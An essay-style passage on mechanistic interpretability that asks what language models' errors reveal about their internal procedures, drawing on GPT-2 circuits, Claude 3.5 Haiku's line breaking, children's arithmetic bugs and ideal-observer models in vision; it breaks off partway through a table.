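The training text suggests which shift ciphers GPT-4 would decode best. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 and 13, because 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13, and less than 3 per cent with any other shift.

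McCoy and colleagues also predicted that the *message* would matter, using Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is how common the output is in general. It should make no difference in a cipher, because only one message could have produced the coded text, so P(input | output) is zero for all the others. But if a network has learned the cipher imperfectly, its estimate of P(input | output) will be slightly above zero for some wrong messages. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for the correct message, an odd string of words, and 0.01 for a fluent sentence that is a thousand times more common. The scores are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the fluent sentence scores higher. GPT-4 made mistakes that look like this. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the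 apocalypse yet."

GPT-4's accuracy followed the same pattern across several tasks:

| Task | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Scrambled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Answer is scrambled words: 53% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
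| Apply a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 × x + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

Backwards sorting does not seem to be harder in itself. McCoy and colleagues checked this with numbers, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending order. Its results on shifts fit less well, because it did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift in their sample of web text. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

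These errors are still errors under the training objective. A perfect predictor of text, given the cipher, the shift and the coded message, would assign nearly all its probability to the correct decoding. The objective explains where an imperfect predictor goes wrong, but does not show that its answers are right by some other standard. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare cases are harder for these models, not impossible. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) supports that reading, since better instructions improved cipher decoding most on the uncommon shifts.

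The accuracies in the table are out of date, but the pattern persisted after GPT-4. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely messages to 47 per cent for the least likely. o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, and it formed acronyms from second letters correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. The gap between common and rare tasks returned when the tasks were harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with i. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained both to predict text and to reason.

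Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6 per cent on the originals to 74.2 per cent on the easy versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8 to 62.9. Someone who judged difficulty by the task would have expected scores to rise. On a subset that Malek and colleagues also retold in a new setting, every model did better on the retold versions than on the easy ones that kept the famous wording. The wording therefore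 contributed to the errors, presumably because it led the models to repeat the published solution.

Other tests gave similar results. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), all nine models did better on genuine riddles than on questions that sound like riddles but have literal answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 91 per cent. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on most classic probability puzzles and an average drop of over 20 per cent on disguised versions. Several models also recommended switching doors in a version of the Monty Hall game-show puzzle that had been altered to make switching wrong.

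In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) looked at the P(output) term more directly. They gave small Gemma and Llama models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters favour no shift, but each model had clear preferences. These preferences differed between models, so they probably aren't explained only by how common each shift is online.

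### When is finding a recipient a problem of its own?

A language model's training objective covers all its text, while a circuit usually covers one small task. Anyone who calls the recipient circuit in GPT-2 correct must therefore argue that choosing the recipient is *separable*, meaning that it has a right answer that can be found without solving the rest of language modelling.

The mathematics seems to make this easy. As *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, the quantity that prediction training minimises is a sum with one term for each word of the training text:

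loss = −Σ log P(next word | words before it)

The loss is a sum over words, so we can split it into the loss on any group of words and the loss on the rest. Separating out the words that name a recipient gives L(recipients) + L(everything else), but this doesn't show that predicting recipients is a separate problem. We could separate out every seventh word in the same way, and nobody would call predicting those words a problem of its own.

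The two parts also share one set of parameters. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this sharing couples the predictions made from contexts of different lengths, and it couples subproblems in the same way. For example, suppose a network has a single adjustable number θ, with L(recipients) = (θ − 1)² and L(everything else) = 9θ². The recipient loss is zero at θ = 1, but the total loss is lowest at θ = 0.1, where the recipient loss is 0.81. Training that fully minimizes the total loss therefore leaves the network poor at finding recipients. A large enough network can avoid such compromises by handling different contexts differently, but it would be risky to assume that GPT-2 small does.

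A more useful split separates two questions about the next word. In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink,

log P(Mary) = log P(one of the two names) + log P(Mary, given that it is one of the two names)

GPT-2 small assigned the two names a combined probability of only about 50 per cent on average, but given that the output was one of them, the probability of the recipient was roughly 97 per cent. The logit difference measures only the choice between the names, so that choice is what has to be separable.

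The reason to rule out the giver when predicting the recipient has to come from how English is used. People mostly give things to others, and when they do give something to themselves, English speakers normally say "himself" or "herself" instead of repeating the name. These facts are a reason to rule out the giver, just as the smoothness of surfaces is a reason to rule out some matches in stereo vision. But if John is the giver, the next words might still be "John's sister", or the recipient might be another person called John. The earlier words also have to signal that a recipient is coming, and "John gave a speech to" could continue with "raise money".

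The choice should also depend on little besides the information the rule uses. In "When Mary, Rex and John went to the park, John gave a bone to", dropping the repeated name leaves two candidates, and choosing between them requires knowing that Rex is probably a dog and that dogs like bones. To find out how often the rule alone settles the answer, researchers would have to check real sentences with several names. The templates in the original study can't show this, because Wang and colleagues built them so that the rule always works. Mathematicians can sometimes derive the best possible predictor for simple artificial data, but not for English.

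Even if the subproblem is separable, the parts that solve it may also serve other purposes. Hamrick and Mohamed recommend comparing what a component does well in isolation with what the larger system requires of it. For example, an image-processing component that ignores an object's position is suitable for deciding whether a picture contains a cat, but not for locating the cat. GPT-2's negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, look like a mistake if the only task is to find the recipient. But if they also curb the model's overconfidence in the many other places where names recur, they could be part of the best solution to predicting text as a whole.

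## What can errors show?

Once researchers have specified the problem a network has to solve, they can use its mistakes as evidence about its method. Correct answers are less informative, because every method that handles the ordinary cases gives the same ones. For example, suppose someone identifies leap years by checking whether the last two digits are divisible by four. Only a year such as 2100 reveals that she isn't using the Gregorian rule, because she counts it as a leap year and the rule does not.

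### Four kinds of error

She could make four kinds of mistakes, which have different implications for the existence claim (she follows the two-digit rule) and the correctness claim (the rule is right for the Gregorian calendar).

| Kind of error | Example | Existence claim | Correctness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the problem boundary | Asked only about "1700", she says it was a leap year, but the questioner meant France | Some support, since the rule gives this answer | No harm, since the year alone doesn't settle the question |
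| From limited resources | In a hurry, she gets 1996 wrong and 2004 right | Support, if mistakes increase with the mental arithmetic the rule requires | No harm, if such mistakes are rare enough |
| Where a shortcut departs from the specified function | She says 2100 will be a leap year | Strong support | Counts against it |
| Scattered | She gets 2018, 2023 and 2031 wrong, and nobody can find a reason | Counts against it | Counts against it |

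Her mistake about 2100 is good evidence that she looks only at the last two digits, because few people who know the full calendar would make it. But it also weakens the claim that her method is correct, because it falls outside the problem boundary. A researcher who predicts a network's failures perfectly may therefore have shown only that the network follows a faulty procedure. To support the claim that the procedure is correct, the failures must also lie at the boundary or be small enough to tolerate.

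Resource errors are the easiest to misuse, since almost any failure can be blamed on a lack of capacity. Mechanistic Validity does not accept failures that reflect "arbitrary implementation limits". Read strictly, this would rule out any network that ever runs short of precision. A fairer reading would accept a limit if the researcher names it and shows that errors increase as inputs require more of the limited resource. Ku and colleagues add a caution from cognitive science, which distinguishes competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). A model may fail because of how a question is phrased, even though it can do the task.

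### Ten errors in a calendar

Suppose a network reads messages and enters meetings in a calendar. Some messages are ambiguous, such as "Let's meet at 7", which could mean morning or evening. A researcher tests the network on 200 messages, 20 of them ambiguous in this way, and checks its entries against what the senders meant. The network gets ten wrong, including seven of the ambiguous ones.

On the boundary hypothesis, the network reads the time correctly whenever the message settles it. The researcher allows for a few slips and gives each error a probability of 0.8 of falling on an ambiguous message. If errors are scattered, the probability is only 0.1, because a tenth of the messages are ambiguous. The probabilities of the observed pattern are then

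boundary: 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.00168

scatter: 0.1⁷ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.000000073

The first number is about 23,000 times the second. Someone who initially thought scatter was 100 times more likely than the boundary hypothesis should now think the boundary hypothesis is about 230 times more likely than scatter.

This calculation treats the ten errors as independent. If all seven ambiguous messages came from one person who always writes "see you at 7", they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Counting them as one gives a ratio of 8 × (2/9)³ ≈ 0.09, which favours scatter by about eleven to one.

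A shortcut could also explain the errors. The network might ignore the words around the hour and always pick the more common reading, such as morning for 7 and afternoon for 3. It would then make an error whenever the sender meant the less common reading. If the test contains few clear messages of that kind, the researcher might expect eight of every ten errors to fall on ambiguous messages. The boundary hypothesis gives the same probability of 0.8, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1, and even a thousand more errors sorted in the same way would not distinguish them. The difference matters to users because a network with the shortcut would enter "7 this evening" as seven in the morning.

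The researcher could start by reading the three errors on clear messages, since the calculation used only their number. If all three turned an evening time into a morning one, the shortcut would look likely. A better test is to write new messages for which the hypotheses give different predictions, such as "Let's meet at 7 this evening". Suppose the boundary hypothesis gives each of these a 2 per cent chance of failure and the shortcut gives 90 per cent. Each failure then favours the shortcut by 45 to 1, and each success favours the boundary hypothesis by 0.98/0.1, or 9.8 to 1. Three successes in a row would favour the boundary hypothesis by about 940 to 1, evidence that a researcher would miss by collecting only errors.

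### Diagnosing children's arithmetic

Cognitive scientists were inferring procedures from errors in the 1970s. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random, because nobody had thought of the procedure he was using. For example, he answered 3,191 for 2,975 + 1,828. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. From the right, 5 + 8 = 13 gives 1, 7 + 2 gives 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gives 1, and 2 + 1 gives 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication.

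Brown and colleagues call a systematic variation on a correct procedure a *bug*. A common bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. This makes 15,300 − 9,522 come to 14,222 instead of 5,778. The bug still gives the right answer when no column requires borrowing, as in 58 − 23 = 35. Bugs are pure examples of shortcut errors. They are strong evidence of the procedure a child is following, and they show that the procedure is wrong, because 15,300 − 9,522 has only one correct answer.

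Different bugs can also give the same answers. In a game called BUGGY, a program plays a pupil with a hidden bug, and teachers try to identify it by setting problems. One game opened with 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers set 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, then announced their theory that when a column came to more than nine, the pupil added the carried 1 to the units digit, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. But adding up all the digits gives the same answers to all three sums (13, 15 and 23). For 21 + 39, the teachers' rule gives 51 and adding up all the digits gives 15. The program answered 15. The teachers had chosen sums too much like the first one, just as the researcher with the calendar had too few clear messages with unusual hours.

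Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, applied this kind of diagnosis to 20,000 test items from 1,300 students. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, required a diagnosis to predict which problems the child will get wrong and the exact digits of each wrong answer, over a whole test. This standard is much more demanding than predicting only which problems the child will get wrong, and random slips are unlikely to meet it.

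A catalogue of bugs can still be too flexible, because a researcher with enough freedom can write a bug to match almost any set of answers. Brown and VanLehn describe their own early catalogue as ad hoc by design, because they wrote it in the most open-ended language they could find. *Repair Theory* therefore tries to derive the bugs from a few principles. It deletes part of the correct procedure, follows what remains until the pupil gets stuck (for example, by having to take one from zero), and then applies a general-purpose repair. The theory has to generate the bugs children have without generating procedures so absurd that experts agree no child would use them.

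Even good theories of this kind left many errors unexplained. A rival model in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* made simple changes to a set of rules, such as leaving one out. It accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 problems, not counting misremembered number facts. It also gave a simpler explanation of the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that diagnostic programs failed on about half of the children they analysed.

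Some of those children may have been more consistent than they looked. The web page *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes VanLehn's later account of "bug migration", in which a pupil with a stable but incomplete procedure gets stuck in the same place each time but improvises a different way past it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because several different wrong answers would fit it.

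### How much error is unavoidable?

Every subtraction problem has a definite answer, but in perception the senses often don't supply enough information to determine the answer. Vision scientists measure the resulting error with an *ideal observer*, a model that does a task as well as the available information allows. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that comparing people with an ideal observer separates information lost in the eye from inefficient decisions later on.

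In *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes*, Kim and Burge (2018) showed three people 3,600 small patches of outdoor scenes and asked them to judge the direction in which the surface at the centre of each patch slanted away. On their scale, the ground is at 90 degrees and the side of a tree trunk is at 0 or 180. When the true value was 60 degrees, people most often answered 0 or 90.

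Kim and Burge's ideal observer measured how brightness, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images changed across each patch. It then searched a database of 600 million laser-based measurements for places with the same three cues, and took the average of their true tilts. Kim and Burge did not fit the model to people's answers, but it reproduced the two peaks at 0 and 90. When cues are unreliable, the best estimate leans towards the most common surfaces, which are the ground and upright things. The model's errors on individual patches also correlated with people's. For some participants, the correlation was almost as high as between two people, which is about the most any model could achieve. All the alternative models that Kim and Burge tried did worse.

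A surface at 60 degrees has a definite tilt, but a small patch may not reveal it. These errors therefore come from the problem itself, and even a nearly optimal solution can make frequent mistakes. The result provides little evidence about procedure, since a brain could give similar answers without containing a lookup table. It also depends on how Kim and Burge defined the task, because their model is optimal for three particular cues and a penalty on squared error. In addition, two of the three participants were Kim and Burge. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* objects more broadly that this approach scores people against whatever the scientist has chosen to specify. That is a good reason to justify the choice of problem, but it does not explain why the model and the participants match on individual patches.

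Comparing people with an ideal observer can also identify errors that come from limited resources. Burge and Geisler (2015), in *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, asked people which of two short films moved faster, using thousands of films and never repeating one. People were only 0.50 to 0.64 times as sensitive as the ideal observer, but their errors followed the same pattern. One added number, which can represent random noise in the nervous system, was enough to predict the detailed results at every speed. The explanation would have been much weaker if each speed had required a different amount of noise. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* adds evidence from depth perception to earlier work on speed suggesting that different people's visual systems perform much the same computation. In the speed study, differences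 in internal noise accounted for almost all the differences in efficiency between people.

### Rules for a fair test

Anyone who wants to use a network's errors to support a correctness claim can borrow from both traditions:

1. Mark the ambiguous inputs and write down the expected errors before running the network. Say which wrong output to expect, and use inputs that played no part in finding the algorithm.
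2. List the plausible shortcuts, and include inputs on which each one would give a different answer from the specified function.
3. Count successes where the theory predicts failure. BUGGY does something similar when it asks teachers to predict a pupil's answers to five new problems, usually three that the bug gets wrong and two that it gets right.
4. Set any allowance for noise or limited capacity once, and apply it to every input.
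5. Report how many errors the theory fails to explain.

Unexpected success can show that a researcher was wrong about which inputs are ambiguous. Suppose the best possible guess about whether "Let's meet at 7" means morning or evening is right 60 per cent of the time. A network would then have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting 20 such messages all right by luck. If it did, it would almost certainly be using information the researcher had overlooked, such as when each message was sent.

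### Where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, used a predicted error to test its account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text wrapped to a fixed width. Such text is common in source code, old emails and court rulings. The specification is to write the next word if it fits on the line and otherwise start a new line. One of the study's prompts wraps at 50 characters, and its last line already has 42. With a space in front, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. A person can see which word fits, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths.

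Gurnee and colleagues found three stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains. They multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average length of a token, and correct for long and short ones.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each attends most strongly to the previous line break at a particular distance from the end of the line. One of these heads alone could not tell 5 remaining characters from 17, but several with different settings can.
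3. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict, and breaks the line if the word is too long.

The evidence for this procedure includes interventions. Gurnee and colleagues could change the model's decision about the line break by replacing its internal count with the average for a different count. Erasing the count did serious damage only where the next token was a line break.

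Gurnee and colleagues also explain why the model represents the count as it does. It stores each count as a point on a curve that winds through six dimensions of the residual stream. If the model used a single dimension for all 150 counts, neighbours would be too close to tell apart unless the largest values were enormous. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions of a stream that all the model's other computations share. A winding curve needs few dimensions and still keeps the counts distinguishable. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere formed a similar rippled curve when each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest.

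This is a good argument that the representation is efficient for a model that has to count characters, but it doesn't explain why a line should break at a given place. A line should break there because, in the documents, people or programs started a new line when the next word would not fit.

Some errors in this task are also unavoidable, because the text never states its line width. If a line of 47 characters ends just before a four-letter word, the width is at least 47 and at most 51, since the word and its space would have brought the line to 52. A later word that ends at character 49 may or may not fit. The first line gives no evidence of the width, and further lines narrow the range, so a perfect solver should make errors early and improve as lines accumulate. Haiku fits this prediction, since it placed line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line at every width tested.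 Even then, perfect counting would not remove all errors, because a model that predicts "tin" will not break the line for "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how close the model comes to the best possible inference about width, so nobody knows how many of its remaining errors are avoidable.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the model on an input designed to mislead it. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@". In git diffs, which are records of changes to code, this string can mark a place where it makes sense to restart the count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. For comparison, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at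 the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones that look like code, disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that received more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

This is strong evidence for the existence claim, although the 180 comparisons all used one passage. Gurnee and colleagues predicted from the mechanism which input would cause an error, and it did. But the procedure fails a clear case of line wrapping, because the line still has 42 characters and "aluminum" still doesn't fit. The procedure could still be right if the task is predicting the training text, since restarting the count at "@@" may help with many git diffs and do harm only in the rare prose passage that contains the string. Defending it on those grounds would require measuring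 how often each case occurs.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later found errors that a slightly inaccurate count can't explain. It compared a language model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained directly on line breaking and the other trained to make its internal counting curve more regular. All three made similar errors close to the right place, but a larger share of the original model's line breaks came 40 to more than 100 characters too early. Direct training brought the average error down to 4.6 characters, so the early breaks probably don't reflect a fixed limit on what the network can do. Some of them may be attempts to end a paragraph, where a short line is normal. If so, they would be errors in line wrapping but might be reasonable predictions of ordinary text.

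## Do the errors of two GPT-2 circuits fit the problems assigned to them?

The website Mechanistic Validity uses GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years as its worked example of a valid correctness claim. It gives a much lower rating to the circuit that names the recipient. Researchers have published mistakes that GPT-2 small makes with each circuit, so we can check whether the right solution would also err in those cases.

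### Predicting when a war ended

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 sentences that stop halfway through a year, like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", then looked at the two digits it predicted next. In this example, any number above 32 counted as right. They varied the start year and the noun, using 120 nouns for things that take time, such as "riot" and "dynasty".

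Hanna and colleagues had to exclude every year that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, such as the multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but 1700 is a single token, so "00" never follows "17" in ordinary text. The researchers also excluded the earliest and latest remaining start year in each century, so that every sentence had at least one right and one wrong answer. That left 768 start years between 1000 and 1899.

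These exclusions make sense for finding a circuit, but they also remove cases at the edge of the problem. A war that began in 1799 can't end in a later year of the 1700s, so a sentence about it would have no right answer.

To score the model, Hanna and colleagues subtracted the probability of the wrong years from the probability of the right ones. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the answer y, then

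probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

If GPT-2 small puts 85 per cent probability on years after 1732, 10 per cent on 1732 or earlier, and 5 per cent on other tokens, its score is 85 minus 10, or 75 per cent. Its average score over 10,000 sentences was 81.7 per cent. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent, the model put at most about 9 per cent on the wrong years on average.

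### Heads copy the year and perceptrons compare it

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching. They took the replacement signals from a copy of each sentence with the start year changed to end in 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, so wrong answers such as 1715 become more likely.

Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence. They attend to "32" and raise its score more than that of any other token. The multilayer perceptrons in the last four layers, 8 to 11, do the comparison. The one in layer 8 mostly feeds the later ones. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year, and the one in layer 11 does so only for roughly the next 50 years.

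Each neuron in a perceptron raises some years and lowers others in a fixed pattern, and the start year changes only the strength of this effect. So no single neuron in layer 10 can compare two years, but the ten most important ones together do so roughly.

To test the circuit on its own, Hanna and colleagues fed the 01 signals to the rest of the model, and the score fell only from 81.7 to 72.7 per cent. When they instead fed the 01 signals to the circuit and the real year to everything else, the score was −36.6 per cent, meaning that GPT-2 small put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. This is good evidence that the comparison runs through these heads and perceptrons.

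It is less clear how the perceptrons compare years. Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that they use a memorised list of which numbers are larger than which. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examined the task with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses the perceptrons' computation as many simpler features. Some features favoured large numbers in general, but one affected the answer only when the start year ended in 11, and another favoured even numbers after odd start years. Goodfire selected all the features using one sentence about a war that began in 1711, so features specific to that year may be overrepresented.

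This is a gap in the existence claim, but it doesn't necessarily affect the correctness claim, because a memorised list that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers computes the same function as a comparison.

### Wars that start after they end

On the original sentences, GPT-2 small's top prediction was always a valid year, and 98.6 per cent of its top five predictions were valid. Zhang and colleagues left this task out of their study of how well circuits reproduce a model's errors because Hanna and colleagues had reported perfect top predictions.

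The errors appear when the sentence changes. Hanna and colleagues first tried other sentences in which a larger second number made sense, such as a war that *started* in 1732 and *ended* in 17-something, or a necklace priced from $1732 to $17-something. GPT-2 small handled both, and the year circuit alone recovered 98.8 and 88.9 per cent of the model's performance, respectively.

Then they swapped the verbs to give "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer has to be 32 or lower. GPT-2 small still predicted years after 1732, using the same circuit. The circuit alone reproduced over 90 per cent of this behaviour, and disrupting its components brought the answers closer to the right ones.

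The same thing happened with a war that lasted "from the year 750 BC to the year 7". Hanna and colleagues count this as an error, since years BC count down. That seems right for most wars, but the sentence is less clear than the one with the swapped verbs, because the final "7" could be the start of a year AD, or the whole year if the war ended in AD 7.

GPT-2 small also failed to use the circuit where it would have helped. After "1732 is smaller than 17", the model should predict a number above 32, and the circuit favours such numbers. Instead, the model always repeated 32, using a different set of heads and perceptrons.

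The errors on sentences with swapped verbs are strong evidence for the existence claim, because the circuit's procedure explains exactly which wrong answers appear. They also count against the correctness claim, because these sentences have a clear answer and the circuit gets it wrong. The reason for preferring later years in "from X to Y" is that things end after they start, and the same fact rules out a start year of 1750 for a war that ended in 1732. A specification could cover only "from X to Y" and treat swapped verbs as a different task, but it would need a reason for excluding them other than the circuit's failure on them.

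### Checking the example of a valid claim

Mechanistic Validity presents the year circuit as meeting all three of its requirements: a specification, a normative account and an error analysis. The normative account is that English constrains the order of years in "from X to Y" phrases, so a model that did not account for this order would predict text badly. This is a reasonable start, but the evidence offered with it has problems.

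On the error analysis, the site states that "Failures cluster at the boundary", where the problem is "genuinely ambiguous". Hanna and colleagues report no such result in the main text or the appendices. On the original sentences, the top prediction was never wrong, so there were no top-prediction errors to cluster. About 1.4 per cent of the top five predictions were wrong, but the paper doesn't list which years these were. The failures it describes are on sentences such as the one with swapped verbs, most of which have clear answers.

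The site also gives the study's range of years as 1000 to 2000, but the years stop at 1899. Its count of 11 sentence frames is about right if one counts every format in the paper. The site reports accuracy on every frame, but GPT-2 small failed on five of them.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the year circuit departs further from the original paper. It attributes the comparison to attention heads called "successor heads", whose weights it says encode the order of the years, whereas Hanna and colleagues attribute it to perceptrons. It also says that running the circuit in isolation was not the main method, but this was their main check. It mentions tests on months, which they did not run. The term "successor heads" comes from a different study, of heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, so the case study has probably merged the two.

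Wrong years received at most 9 per cent of the probability, but that share might still cluster at the boundary. The most plausible place is the start year itself, because "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 1732" is odd but possible, and the scoring counts it as wrong. A researcher could measure how much of the misplaced probability falls on that year.

Even a large share could come from either ambiguous sentences or weak suppression by the perceptrons. The attention heads carry the start year forward by raising its score, and the perceptrons then have to lower that score. If they sometimes lower it too little, GPT-2 small will repeat the start year whether or not the sentence allows it. To separate the two explanations, one could test sentences that rule out a same-year ending, such as "The war dragged on for several years, from 1732 to 17". Only the errors caused by weak suppression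 should remain.

So the website's requirements may well be sound, but the year circuit does not show that any language-model circuit has met them.

### How the verdict changes with the standard

The probabilities that GPT-2 small gives to later years drop about 15 to 20 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages last in the training text.

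The drop is irrelevant if the problem is arithmetic, because 99 is greater than 32 just as 33 is. A model that gave equal probability to all 67 numbers from 33 to 99 would get a perfect probability difference of 100 per cent, compared with GPT-2 small's 81.7. But its predictions would imply that wars and riots both last 34 years on average. If the problem is predicting text, that model is worse than GPT-2 small, and the drop is part of a good answer.

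Whether other behaviour looks like an error also depends on the standard. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small lists of years from one century in random order, such as "1743, 1712, 1786, 17". After a short list, the model mostly predicted a year later than the last one, but this preference weakened as the lists grew longer and was gone once they reached 20 years. The year circuit was again responsible, and Hanna and colleagues took the behaviour as a sign that GPT-2 small is poor at recognising when a later year is needed. But lists of years in books and articles probably run forwards more often than not, so a sensible predictor of text would do roughly the same. It would predict a later year at first and stop favouring one after seeing 20 years in no order.

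| What GPT-2 small does | Arithmetic: give a larger number | Dates: nothing ends before it starts | Predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts later years after "lasted from 1732 to 17" | Right | Right | Right |
| Gives less probability to years more than 15 to 20 years later | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Sensible |
| Predicts later years after "ended in 1732 and started in 17" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
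| Predicts later years after a short random list | Right | No right answer | Probably sensible |

The circuit does best when judged as arithmetic, but that standard is the hardest to justify, because people don't write sentences about wars in order to name a larger number. Judged as text prediction, the circuit could be close to right on the original sentences, but testing this would require comparing GPT-2 small's probabilities with how long wars and riots last in real documents. Goodfire proposed a related study of how the noun affects the prediction, but had not yet carried it out.

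### Year comparison in other models

The sentence about the war has become a standard test, and in 2026 several studies looked for the corresponding circuit in other models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used it to test three language models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. All three gave a valid year 99.6 per cent of the time. In each model, Xu knocked out the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year.

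Pythia's accuracy fell by 69 percentage points. OLMoE's fell by 5, slightly less than when Xu knocked out a set of heads that attend to the previous token. OLMo's fell by less than 1, although its preference for later years became weaker. Knocking out five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on any of the three models. The models therefore depend on different heads to give the same answers. Xu's experiments did not test the perceptrons, to which Hanna and colleagues attribute most of the computation. The set-up also calls for some caution, because Xu found that GPT-2 small preferred the recipient's name only 57 per cent of the time, against the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured.

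*Beyond Patching* (November 2026) found that the comparison in the smaller Pythia-160M is spread over five attention heads and the late perceptrons. It describes GPT-2 small's circuit as concentrated in two attention heads, with no comparable role for perceptrons. This conflicts with Hanna and colleagues' account, so even where the original circuit appears to be depends partly on the method.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, instead asked six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families purely arithmetical questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" The models answered between 98.1 and 99.8 per cent of 1,000 such questions correctly. In the Qwen models, one or two attention heads produced the signal that separates "yes" from "no". In Llama and Gemma, the signal was already present before the most important heads and seemed to come from many components.

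This question avoids the dispute about wars and riots, since arithmetic alone determines the right answer. But a network could still get a high score on random numbers by using a shortcut. If the numbers are spread evenly from 1000 to 9999, only one pair in 90 shares its first two digits. A network that compared just those two digits, and guessed when they matched, would be right about 99.4 per cent of the time. That is above the lowest score in the study, and 1,000 questions are too few to distinguish it from the highest. Testing pairs such as 1923 and 1927 would quickly show whether the network uses this shortcut.

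The differences between models mean that others may not make GPT-2 small's mistakes, but these differences are not evidence against correctness. Xu used only the original form of sentence, and Bhardia and colleagues asked only whether one number was greater than another, so neither study shows whether newer models would also predict that a war ended before it began. Common measures would hide such errors. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which follows the ability during training, counts a sentence as correct whenever the probability difference is above zero, so a model that put 51 per cent on later years and 49 per cent on earlier ones would pass.

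### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues describe the recipient task in two ways. Their three-step algorithm drops every repeated name and outputs the one that is left. They also define the answer as the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. This definition is a specification, since it determines the right output but not how to find it.

The algorithm and the specification agree on all the original sentences, where only the giver's name occurs twice. They disagree on passages like "John and Mary went to the park. Mary felt cheerful. John gave a flower to". John is the subject of the last clause, so the specification gives Mary. The algorithm drops both names and has nothing left to output.

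Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to write passages of this kind. They also wrote control passages in which the extra sentence was about the giver.

| Extra sentence | Average logit difference | GPT-2 small prefers the giver |
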